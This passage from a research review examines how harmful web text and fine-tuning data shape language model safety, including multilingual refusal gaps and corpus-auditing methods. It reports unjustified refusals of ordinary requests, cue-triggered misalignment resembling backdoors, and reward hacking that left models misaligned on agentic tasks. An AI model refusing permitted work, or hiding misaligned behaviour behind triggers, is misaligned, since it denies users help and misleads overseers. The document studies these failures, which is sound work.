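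They also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the bad training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model will link the behaviour to the instruction and not adopt it in general. This mostly works on ordinary questions, but it can be hard to foresee which cues will bring the behaviour back. In one test, the team trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without any instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave Hitler as their name. With the training instruction they nearly always did, and they often did even when told never to adopt an unexpected character. In other tests, training a model on its own answers or including written reasoning in the examples weakened the effect of such cues but did not always remove it.

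Even one of the original comparison sets produced misalignment in response to a cue. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for teaching passed the ordinary tests, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question had a classroom framing, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

In most of these experiments, the effect is strongest on subjects close to the bad data, with or without harmless data mixed in. Adding harmless data mainly removes the effect on more distant subjects. The regression model of Clarke and colleagues would lead us to expect this pattern, but their models trained on risky financial advice still gave some misaligned answers to general questions even when that advice was heavily diluted.

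### Accidental cues in commercial models

Developers of commercial models assemble fine-tuning data from many separate sets, each with its own subject and style. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn accidental links between style and behaviour from these sets. If all the programming examples use formal language, a model may answer a formal question with code.

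One search tool combines features of prompts, such as a language or a way of phrasing a question, and keeps the combinations that produce a chosen kind of failure. It found failures in every commercial model tested. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request as dangerous and probably illegal, apparently because the request mentioned invoices and vouchers. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a worried parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle.

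For each model and type of failure, the team counted how many of the tool's 75 best prompts caused the failure. For unjustified refusals, the share ranged from 1% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for four other commercial models, including GPT-5.1. These figures measure how easily the tool could find failures, not how often users encounter them. The failures were repeatable. When the team reworded the prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each, most types of failure still occurred tens of per cent of the time.

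Murray and colleagues traced failures to their sources only in Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. Many of those failures had simple causes, such as an unnoticed correlation within one data set. The researchers could not check the cause in the commercial models, whose training data is secret. The failures are mostly odd rather than dangerous, but they matter here because ordinary, well-meant training data can create the sort of cue that Dubiński's team created on purpose.

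Harmful behaviour that depends on a cue has also appeared in a more realistic setting. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave chat-based safety training to models that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks. The misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

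### From fine-tuning to pretraining

These results make some kinds of spread from web text plausible. Base models can become emergently misaligned, so the effect does not require assistant training, and answers that real people wrote on a website can cause it. Because harmful text is heavily diluted in a web corpus, the experiments suggest looking for harm first in responses to prompts that share cues with a pocket of harmful text, such as its format and vocabulary, and only then for a general change in the model's character.

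These experiments can't show how large any such effect would be. The smallest share of insecure code for which Dubiński's team reports an effect is 5% of the training set. In the invented hobby example from the start, dangerous pages made up 0.0004% of the corpus, a share over 10,000 times smaller.

The order of training also differs. Models are trained on harmful web text before the fine-tuning that produces an assistant, so the closest parallel is the experiment that ended with harmless training, which left very little misalignment. That is mildly reassuring, but pretraining is far longer than training on the few thousand examples of insecure code in that experiment, and what it teaches may be harder to undo.

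Another difference is that the assistant gives all the bad advice in the fine-tuning sets, while on the web it comes from forum users and bloggers. A base model has to predict what each of them would write, so it could learn that users of a certain kind of forum give dangerous tips without becoming more likely to give them as an assistant. The fine-tuning experiments don't test this.

There is little direct evidence from pretraining. Among the experiments with planted text, the closest is by Alber and colleagues, who planted false medical articles but tested models only on medical questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues cite one other relevant result, by Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that tendencies towards good or bad behaviour acquired in pretraining continue to influence a model later. This supports the idea that pretraining can shape a model's general conduct, but doesn't show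 that bad advice on a single subject is enough to do so.

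## Are models less safe in some languages because of the web text?

Some models refuse far fewer harmful requests in languages with little text on the web. The evidence suggests that this is less because of harmful web text than because of safety training, which developers do mostly in English and a few other major languages and which carries over poorly to the rest. Harmful web text can't be ruled out as a contributing cause, though, because audits of web text in these languages count pornography and junk pages but not scams or dangerous advice.

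### What the text looks like in each language

Early multilingual corpora were often of very poor quality. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of text in Lombard, a language of northern Italy, describes a 2022 study in which Kreutzer and colleagues checked 100 random samples from each of 205 corpora. They found that corpora in smaller languages often lacked usable text or contained the wrong language. In one collection of paired English and Lombard sentences, only 12% of the pairs were correct translations.

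A newer corpus looks considerably better. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, describe a collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. For 23 of the languages, native or fluent speakers read random documents, 348 per language on average. They marked pornography, text in the wrong language and unnatural text, which includes keyword lists written for search engines and obvious machine translation. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for some of the languages, as percentages of documents:

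| Language | Pornography | Unnatural text | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0–2 | 0–5 | 0–1 |
| Japanese | 0–2 | 13–23 | 0–1 |
| Czech | 0–1 | 24–30 | 0–1 |
| Slovak | 0–0 | 4–9 | 0–2 |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 2–7 | 2–7 | 0–3 |
| Hindi | 0–1 | 1–6 | 0–4 |
| Yoruba | 0–3 | 0–5 | 4–11 |
| Asturian | 0–1 | 2–8 | 19–31 |
| Bosnian | 0–0 | 3–8 | 66–75 |

Pornography is rare in all of them. The paper on the previous release, *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), found similar rates, with 0–2% in most languages and a maximum of 6% in Turkish. Wrong-language text is mainly a problem for languages related to a larger one. Most of the "Bosnian" documents are in Serbian, and many of the "Asturian" ones are in Spanish.

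Unnatural text doesn't become more common as languages get smaller. Yoruba has about as little as English, and Czech has the most. However, the Czech figure depends heavily on the reviewer, since one marked 34% of texts as unnatural and another marked 1%.

Small languages differ more clearly in where their text comes from. In up to 25 of the HPLT datasets, many of them for African languages, websites with biblical text supply more than half of the documents. Biblical text is unlikely to teach a model fraud or bad medical advice, but it leaves little room in the data for sound advice on either subject.

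### A content farm in Slovak

A sample of a few hundred documents can miss a small cluster of harmful ones that a search of the whole corpus would find. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) used an AI agent to search all 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2 for systematic defects. A native speaker then labelled a sample of the documents without knowing why the team had chosen each one.

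The largest defect was a farm of 1.4 million machine-generated pages on free web hosting. It made up 5.3% of the Slovak documents but 12.3% of the words, because its pages were more than twice as long as average. In one crawl from 2023, it supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled farm pages to be defective, compared with 2 of 25 random pages.

The Slovak farm's pages are a large share of the Slovak text but only about 0.03% of FineWeb2, which has about 5 billion documents by Oepen's count.

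The farm passed FineWeb2's filters, and 86.6% of it would have passed stricter ones too. FineWeb2 uses one recipe for over a thousand languages, and its builders could not test each language separately. One filter removes text in closely related languages, but it runs only on languages where the builders had measured more than 10% contamination. It did not run on Slovak, where the audit found some Czech pages and some mixed Czech-Slovak pages. Each kind made up less than 0.2% of documents. The audit also found adult spam stuffed with keywords, and each search rule for it matched at most 0.4% of documents.

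The agent also reported a content farm of machine-translated pages, but the native speaker found only 1 of 14 defective. The labels record whether a page is useful and written in good Slovak, so a fluent translation would pass. They don't record whether a page is dangerous, and most of the defects here are junk rather than harmful advice.

The audit shows that filters shared across languages can miss a large concentration of harmful text in one language. It doesn't compare Slovak with English, which also has content farms, so it doesn't show whether the same filters would have caught a similar farm in English.

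### How often models refuse

The clearest measurements of the safety gap come from older, small models. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three open models the same kinds of harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. They classed languages that make up more than 1% of Common Crawl as high-resource and those that make up less than 0.1% as low-resource. The six low-resource languages were Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba.

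| Model | Refusals of harmful requests, high-resource | Refusals of harmful requests, low-resource | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 57 |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% | 44 |

The average was 78.9% in the seven languages in between, such as Arabic, Hindi and Korean, so most of the drop was in the smallest languages.

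A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still fail to give a harmful answer, because it may not understand the request or write the language well enough. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) measured how often models gave harmful answers in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language. GPT-4o mini gave them to 18% of requests in English and 41% in Yoruba. Two Llama models and Qwen3 32B had rates 12 to 15 percentage points higher in Pidgin than in English. But Qwen3 and the smaller Llama model gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave slightly fewer in Yoruba than in English, and its rate in Pidgin was almost the same as in English.

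Government AI institutes found a smaller gap when they jointly tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, most of them widely spoken (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Both models stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English scores in every language. English wasn't always the safest language. On questions about privacy, one model scored 8 points lower in English than in its best other language, and the other scored 14 points lower.

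All of these gaps are smaller than one that researchers reported for GPT-4 in 2023. According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), GPT-4 complied with up to 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages and under 15% in high-resource ones. The models and tests differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic's models show almost no gap in the languages for which it has published separate results. The system card, or safety report, that Anthropic released with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gives the share of harmless responses to harmful requests in seven languages. Subtracting each figure from 100% gives the share of responses that the test counted as harmful:

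| Language | Mythos Preview | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Chinese | 2.5% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| French | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Russian | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Arabic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Korean | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Hindi | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

English has the highest rate for two of the models and the second highest for the third. This may be partly because the models are slightly more cautious in other languages. Opus 4.6 refused 1.1% of harmless requests in Hindi and Arabic, compared with 0.4% in English. If the requests in each language weren't exact translations, the English ones may also have been harder.

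Aziz and colleagues count Arabic, Hindi and Korean as medium-resource languages. The small open models refused harmful requests 9 percentage points less often in medium-resource languages than in high-resource ones, a gap that has probably closed in at least one company's models. None of Anthropic's seven languages is low-resource.

Later figures are harder to interpret because they combine languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, across the same seven languages, 94.7% of responses were harmless for the model alone and 99.5% in the company's chat app, where the model receives extra safety instructions. A combined figure can hide a weak language, just as it can hide a weak topic. For example, six languages at 97% and one at 81% would also average 94.7%.

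Google reports safety results as changes from one model to the next. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the rate of safety violations across several unnamed languages was 5.4 percentage points higher than for the previous model, while the result on the main text safety test improved by 0.4 points. Google gives no starting level, so the 5.4-point rise could be from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%. Google reviewed the responses behind such declines in safety results by hand and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious. Earlier in the year, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* showed a change of less than 0.2 points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sorts the results of its main content safety tests by type of harm, not by language.

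The safety gap in current leading models appears to be very small for several widely spoken languages, but its size in languages such as Khmer and Yoruba remains unclear. These tests measure whether models help with harmful requests, not how often they produce misinformation in each language. A model could refuse to plan a fraud in Swahili but still repeat a false health claim in the same language.

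### Five possible causes

Low-resource languages tend to have several disadvantages at once, including little safety training, few reliable pages and poor translation tools. A comparison of finished models can't separate these, but each explanation predicts a different result in a suitable experiment:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Harmful web text in the language | Removing that text from pretraining narrows the gap, with the same fine-tuning |
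| Too little safety training in the language | The gap appears or widens during safety training, and examples in the language narrow it |
| Weaker comprehension | The model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones |
| Splitting words into many tokens | Changing only how the model splits text narrows the gap |
| Errors in translation or scoring | The gap disappears when native speakers write the questions and judge the answers |

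### Harmful text in the language

Research on harmful web text and research on refusals barely overlap in the low-resource languages they cover. Aziz and colleagues tested refusals in six such languages, and Oepen and colleagues had speakers check web text in only one of them, Yoruba. The Yoruba text had about the same rates of pornography and unnatural text as the English text. This is only one language, and the reviewers didn't count bad advice, but they found no sign that Yoruba text is unusually harmful.

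The experiment with Chinese state news showed that text in one language can change a model's answers in that language. The effect was strongest in Chinese and in languages that share its characters. This is the closest evidence here on how far the effects of slanted text carry over between languages, and it suggests that harmful text concentrated in one language would mostly affect that language and its close relatives. But the experiment measured political opinions, and a model might repeat a government's view of itself without becoming more willing to help with a crime.

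Models learn to refuse mainly in fine-tuning, so web text is not an obvious cause when a model fails to refuse. A harmful answer in Khmer may also come from pages in other languages, because a model can express in one language what it learned in another. Harmful web text in a language would more plausibly affect answers to questions that a model has no reason to refuse, such as how to treat a fever or whether an investment is sound, and refusal tests don't cover these questions.

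### Safety training that carries over poorly

According to *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, earlier research found that one common kind of safety training cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. If these are relative reductions, and a base model gives harmful answers to 50% of requests in every language, training would lower the rate to 27.5% in high-resource languages and 40% in low-resource ones. The 12.5-point gap would come entirely from the safety training, even if the web text were equally clean in both groups.

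Such training could fail because the model doesn't detect that a request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. Aziz and colleagues tested which was happening. They averaged each model's internal activity over harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference as a "harmfulness direction". They then scored each new request by how strongly the model's activity pointed in that direction.

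The scores also distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages. In most of the languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in several cases where the model rarely refused. So the models had information about the harm. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, and fewer reached the level at which the models usually refuse.

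In an invented example, a model refuses any request that scores above 5 for harmfulness. In English, harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2, so the model refuses nearly all the harmful ones. In Khmer, harmful requests average 5 and harmless ones 0. The two groups are still easy to tell apart, but about half of the harmful requests fall below 5. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 for Khmer would restore most of the refusals without teaching the model any more Khmer.

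The researchers based a fix on this principle. Using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, they adjusted the threshold and then strengthened or removed the harmfulness signal while the model was answering. Before the fix, the models refused 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.8% of harmless ones, a difference of about 34 points. The fix raised the difference to 54.5 points without retraining the models. For Qwen and Gemma, using examples only from high-resource languages also helped.

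The repair by itself doesn't identify the cause, since strengthening a signal that leads to refusal could work no matter what had weakened it. The scores are better evidence because they make a complete failure to recognise harm unlikely, though some requests were still not refused after the researchers added the signal.

Examples from one low-resource language often helped with others. In Gemma, the classifier's F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 both on the language that supplied the examples and on the others. On the other languages, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.79 in Qwen and from 0.80 to 0.63 in Llama. Developers may therefore not need safety examples in every language, but how well this works depends on the model.

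*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from tests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of language and model, harmful requests produced less than 10% of the internal refusal signal they produced in English. Like Aziz's team, its researchers think the models represent the harmful ideas but don't connect them to refusal. But they doubt that models have one representation of harm for all languages, and Aziz's repair depends on a largely shared one. The choice of reference language may explain part of the difference, since in two of Aziz's three models, a direction pooled from ten languages influenced refusal more than one taken from English alone.

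### Comprehension and tokens

Poor comprehension can make a model look safer. In the Yoruba study, the Aya 101 model gave harmful answers 35 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English, but it scored only 0.28 for comprehension in Yoruba. The researchers attribute its low rate of harmful answers to poor comprehension, not better safety training. They give the same explanation for Qwen3 and the smaller Llama model, which, compared with English, looked safer in Yoruba but less safe in Pidgin.

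A model may therefore be least safe in languages it understands moderately well, because it can give a usable answer to a harmful request but may not refuse. In a language it barely understands, its answers are too useless to be harmful. In a language it understands as well as English, it may refuse as reliably as it does in English. Small models probably understand Pidgin moderately well, because much of its vocabulary comes from English.

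Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page reports that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves 99.2% of its English score in both Swahili and Bengali. Smaller models lag a little, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 95.4% in Bengali. If weak comprehension were the main cause of the safety gap between languages, Fable 5.2 should be about as safe in Swahili as in English. A large remaining gap would suggest that safety training is the main cause instead.

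*LSR* also gives tokenization, the splitting of words into pieces, as part of the explanation. Tokenizers are usually trained on text with little material in small languages, so they break words in those languages into more and shorter pieces. This may make it harder for the model to connect a harmful request with similar ones in English. The explanation is plausible, but the higher rates in Pidgin suggest that tokenization isn't the whole cause, since many Pidgin words should split much as English ones do. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in how they split text.

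### Errors in the tests

Scoring errors can be as large as the gap a test is meant to measure. In the government test, an AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu answers, while the difference between English and other languages was only about 10 to 15%. In the most common error, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, which would make a model look safer than it is.

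Other errors make models look less safe, as Google found when it reviewed the apparent decline in Gemini 3.8 Flash. But in Aziz's study, the judge was more likely to mark a non-refusal as a refusal than to miss a real one, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower than reported.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that tests with open-ended answers often confuse unsafe behaviour with an inability to write grammatically. In the government test, one model answered a Telugu question about a man in Yokohama with partly incomprehensible text that switched into English and discussed the actress Reese Witherspoon. The reviewers added a "not applicable" label for answers that were hard to classify as safe or unsafe.

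These errors don't explain the whole gap. Vij and colleagues based their published rates on human judgements and still found somewhat lower scores outside English. They also attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. But each language had few reviewers and only one run, so small differences between languages aren't reliable.

### Dialects, local scams and local health beliefs

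Most of these tests began as English questions, and translating them doesn't adapt them to local law and customs. The Canadian team in the government exercise translated its questions into Cantonese for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, one question about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything harmful, because the copyright had expired in Canada. Machine translation also repeatedly confused Cantonese with Mandarin, so the reviewers had to rewrite much of the translated text.

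The way a model refuses can vary by language. Reviewers found that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which speakers might consider impolite. Some Cantonese and Farsi answers steered the user towards a legal alternative without stating a refusal. A judge looking for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss these indirect refusals.

The study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili is one attempt to go beyond translation. Its test set, LoDNA, pairs each literal translation with a version that local speakers would find more natural in their culture. The models represented the two versions very similarly, scoring 0.95 to 0.996 where 1 is identical, but the representations became less similar across the model's layers. High similarity is only weak evidence that a model captures local details, because language models can represent even loosely related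 texts similarly.

Testing a model on local versions of general harms doesn't show how it handles harms that exist only locally. A translated question about investment fraud wouldn't show whether the model can identify a scam that works through a regional payment service, and a question about vaccines and autism wouldn't show what it says about a herbal cure for a disease that is known in only one region. Web text is more likely to affect a model's answers on such subjects than whether it refuses a request. If most documents in a language come from biblical websites, a few hundred pages promoting the cure could be most of the model's training text about the disease in that language.

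Text from larger languages can also crowd out local advice. In the vaccine test by Waight's team, for example, GPT-4o usually gave the American schedule. Those answers could pass a safety test translated from American English.

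## How can such pockets be found before training?

An auditor can find many pockets by sorting a corpus into small groups of pages and comparing how often a harm classifier flags the pages in each group. The classifier can make many mistakes on single pages and still reveal a group with several times the usual share of harmful pages. This works much less well for advice that is fluent, well meant and wrong, because classifiers rarely flag it. The methods that might catch such advice cost more, or work only if someone already suspects the falsehood.

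The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the documents by topic, website and language.
2. Score every document for harm.
3. Compare each group's rate with the average.
4. Have people read a sample from the groups with unusually high rates.

The audits of English corpora described earlier carried out parts of this, but none published the comparison in step 3.

### Groups are easier to judge than pages

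In the hobby example from the start, 4,000 of the 20,000 hobby pages give dangerous advice. A random audit of 1 million of the corpus's 1 billion pages would find about 4 of them. A random sample of 200 hobby pages should contain about 40, ten times as many for a five-thousandth of the reading. That is enough to estimate the share of hobby pages that are harmful at between roughly 14 and 26%.

But the auditor first needs a reason to look at the hobby. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Across the corpus it would produce about 10 million false alarms, and the harmful hobby pages would be about one in 3,000 of everything it flagged. Within the hobby, the result is much clearer:

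Correct flags: 80% × 4,000 = 3,200

False alarms: 1% × 16,000 = 160

Share flagged: 3,360 / 20,000 = 16.8%

If the rest of the corpus were harmless, the background rate would be close to 1%. With a more realistic 3% of toxic pages elsewhere, it would be about 3.4%, and the hobby's rate would still be five times as high. The auditor can also correct for the classifier's errors by rearranging the earlier formula for the flagged share:

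local share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the hobby this gives (16.8 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 20%, which is the true figure.

The correction assumes that the classifier is as accurate on the hobby's pages as on the pages used to test it. If the dangerous advice is polite and well written, the classifier might catch only 5% of it. It would then flag 1.8% of the hobby's pages, below the background rate of 3.4%, and the hobby would look cleaner than average.

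False alarms also vary by topic. Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier to imitate their GPT-4o labels. Its recall for toxic pages was 0.81, close to the figure in this example, but most of its false alarms were pages that report on harm. A classifier could therefore flag a large share of pages on topics with a lot of this reporting, such as drug treatment or online fraud, even if those topics contain little toxic text.

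### Reading the suspicious groups

Only people who read the pages can tell these cases apart. If 500 groups have high rates, reading 200 pages from each would mean 100,000 pages. An auditor can start with 20 random pages from each group, which is 10,000 in total. If a fifth of a group's pages are harmful, those 20 will include at least one harmful page 99% of the time. The auditor can then read more from the groups where the first 20 included several harmful pages.

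The sample should include pages that the classifier did not flag, since only those pages can show what it misses. A few groups with ordinary rates of flagged pages are worth reading for the same reason. The people reading the sample also need to know the subject. Someone who has never canned food would probably not notice that a salsa recipe has half the acid it needs.

### Sorting by topic

The 24 topics of WebOrganizer are too broad to reveal a pocket as small as the hobby. The company Essential AI used much finer categories for *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 23.6 billion pages. Each page has 12 labels, including a library-style subject code that narrows, for example, from science to mathematics to algebra. Other labels cover the type of page and its technical correctness. A model with 500 million parameters, trained to imitate one with 32 billion, assigned the labels. Its agreement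 with other labellers was within 3% of the larger model's.

The labelling took about 90,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor), or about a week on 512 processors. At that rate, labelling 1 billion pages would take around 3,800 GPU-hours. Once the labels exist, a researcher can select the pages on a subject with a query that takes minutes to write. Essential AI used the labels to assemble training text on mathematics, code, science and medicine, not to look for harm.

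The technical correctness label is one of the few here that could help find falsehoods. But the small model learned it from a larger model's judgements, so it probably repeats the larger model's mistakes. It may also give a good score to a page whose only fault is a missing safety step.

### Clustering

Clustering groups pages without a list of subjects. A model first turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that pages with similar content have similar lists. A common method called k-means then works as follows:

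1. Choose a number of clusters and a starting point for the centre of each.
2. Assign every page to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its pages.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

Wettig and colleagues grouped their 200-billion-token corpus into 24 clusters. The clusters matched their topic labels much more closely than their format labels (0.46 against 0.13, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), and the figures hardly changed with 576 clusters. Clustering may therefore separate one hobby from another, but it is likely to mix a hobby's forum threads with its official manuals. If the forums are dangerous and the manuals are sound, combining clusters with format labels would show the problem more clearly.

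The clusters also have to be small. If a billion pages were split into 576 clusters, each would hold 1.7 million on average. The hobby's pages would make up about 1% of their cluster and would raise its flagged share from 1% to only about 1.2%. An average of 20,000 pages per cluster requires about 50,000 clusters, which are easier to create in stages, by splitting each large cluster again.

Clusters have no labels, so someone has to read a few pages from each to learn what it contains. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes embeddings that are easier to interpret, made with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a list of features, most of them inactive for any given text. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a subject or a tone, so an auditor can see what the pages in a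 cluster have in common. These embeddings take more computation than ordinary ones, and the autoencoder may have no feature for a rare hobby if its training text included little about it.

### Websites, dates and languages

Sorting by website takes almost no computation, because each page usually comes with its address. But most websites are small. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, about 18,500 sites had more than 1,000 documents and 14.7 million had fewer.

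Small harmless sites can look suspicious by chance. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a harmless site of 50 pages has about a 1.4% chance of getting three or more flags, which means at least 6% of its pages are flagged. Among a million such sites, around 14,000 would reach that level. An auditor can reduce these errors by pooling small sites that share a topic or a hosting service. The Slovak content farm, for example, was spread over free web hosting.

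Comparing crawls from different dates can also help. That farm made up a much larger share of one crawl than of the Slovak text as a whole, so such a comparison would have made it far more obvious.

Checking pages against a list of known bad websites takes the fewest resources of any method, but it misses text that has spread to other sites, as most of the Chinese state wording had. It also misses unsafe canning recipes on a well-regarded food blog.

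A suspected pocket is usually best compared with the average for its language. A classifier trained mostly on English may have a different recall and false-alarm rate in Slovak or Yoruba, so in a comparison with the whole corpus, differences in classifier error would look like real differences in harm.

### Searching for known claims

A full-text index lets an auditor search a whole corpus for a phrase. Altemir Marinas and colleagues built one for 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb2 text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. Their software reduces each word to its stem and records which pages contain that stem and where. It ranks pages higher when they use the rarer search words often relative to their length.

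The German text, 634 gigabytes, took nearly eight hours to index and another six to merge into one file. The average page in one English crawl was 4 kilobytes, so indexing a billion such pages at the same speed would take about 50 hours, not counting the merging. Searches for words and exact phrases took less than 0.2 seconds on average in every language. Searches that allow for misspellings were slower, at 3.5 seconds in German.

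They also compared the index with two alternatives. A Bloom filter is faster to build and needs little memory, but it can only show that a term is definitely absent or possibly present, not which pages contain it. Infini-gram finds exact strings of words quickly but doesn't support searches that combine terms with "and", "or" and "not".

The team tested how fast the index is, but not how accurately it finds harmful content. The team's examples show that accuracy is difficult to achieve. As noted earlier, most of the top results for "vaccines cause autism" did not promote the claim. A search for "transtrenders", a disparaging word for some transgender people, also returned the website of Transtrend, an investment company, presumably because the two words share a stem.

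An index is more useful for finding pages about a claim than for judging them. People or a language model can then sort the pages into those that support the claim and those that dispute it, and calculate what share falls on each side. Jia and colleagues made a similar comparison for 12 medical claims.

Omissions are harder to search for. An auditor could find salsa canning recipes with no acid at all by looking for those that never mention lemon juice, lime juice or vinegar. But many of the unsafe blog recipes that Savoie and Perry checked probably included some acid, but too little. To catch those, the auditor would have to extract the amounts from each recipe and compare them with a safe standard. A language model could do the extraction for thousands of pages, but someone would still have to know that acid matters and supply the standard.

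### Matching against known texts

An auditor who knows the harmful source can search for its wording, as Waight and colleagues did with scripted Chinese news. This method misses paraphrases, and it misses translations unless the auditor has the source text in that language. It also can't find falsehoods that many people repeat in their own words, as they do with most bad advice on hobby forums.

A database of facts avoids this problem in principle, but the medical check by Alber and colleagues produced many false alarms. Suppose it caught 91.9% of harmful web pages, the same share as in models' output, and flagged half of the harmless ones. It would then flag 58% of pages in a topic that was one-fifth harmful and 50% in a clean topic. With 20,000 pages, that difference would not be due to chance, but the false alarm rate could easily vary by more than that between subjects.

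### Tracing a bad answer to its source

A developer can also start from a harmful answer and look for the training pages that made it more likely. Nobody has to recognise those pages as harmful first, so this could in principle catch fluent falsehoods. However, it requires a model that has already trained on the pages, so before a full training run the developer would need a small trial model or an earlier model trained on much the same corpus.

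Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if one page were missing from the training data. Retraining without each page in turn would be far too expensive, so the estimate uses gradients. The gradient of a text shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's loss on that text. If a page and an answer have similar gradients, training on the page also makes the answer more likely:

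influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(page)

Here g is the gradient and H describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. H is too large to compute for a language model, so each method approximates it, and the simplest leaves it out.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence with a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of both halves of a fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test questions that the original model got right and the second model got wrong. Then they checked how many of the ten sentences each method ranked as most influential for each question had the property.

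The best result was 86% for one grammatical construction, but for facts it was 35% on a corpus of openly licensed text and 26% on Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top results from one of the better methods were sentences that named only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% were sentences that named both halves. An auditor who traced a false claim about vaccines might likewise get a list of pages that merely mention vaccines.

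Facts were also hard to isolate. Removing every sentence that supported them lowered the models' accuracy by only three to four percentage points, which suggests that many of their correct answers came from related text or from guessing likely answers.

Evidence is mixed on whether influence functions beat keyword search. Sindlinger and colleagues found that they did for facts, but ranked sentences by the difference between each sentence's scores for a true statement and a false one. This handicaps keyword search because the two statements differ only in the answer. They cite an earlier study by Chang and colleagues in which keyword search was better at finding pages that state a fact. They also cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where pages supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30 to 55% of the time.

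Reproducing the experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours, which is considerable given that they use models far smaller than commercial ones and score only about 5 million sentences at a time.

### When removing influential pages doesn't help

Removing the documents with the highest scores may not reduce toxic output much. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model to training documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents cut it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

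The document scores had combined several signals, including common words that toxic and harmless text share and single odd words in harmless pages. When Coalson's team scored individual tokens instead and suppressed what the model learned from about 2% of them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Suppressing the tokens chosen with the small model also reduced toxicity in models of up to 1 billion parameters. But the larger models trained on the same text, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a new corpus. Matlin and colleagues argue that comparisons between such methods should count the full cost of finding the data, since a cheap classifier might do as well on the same budget.

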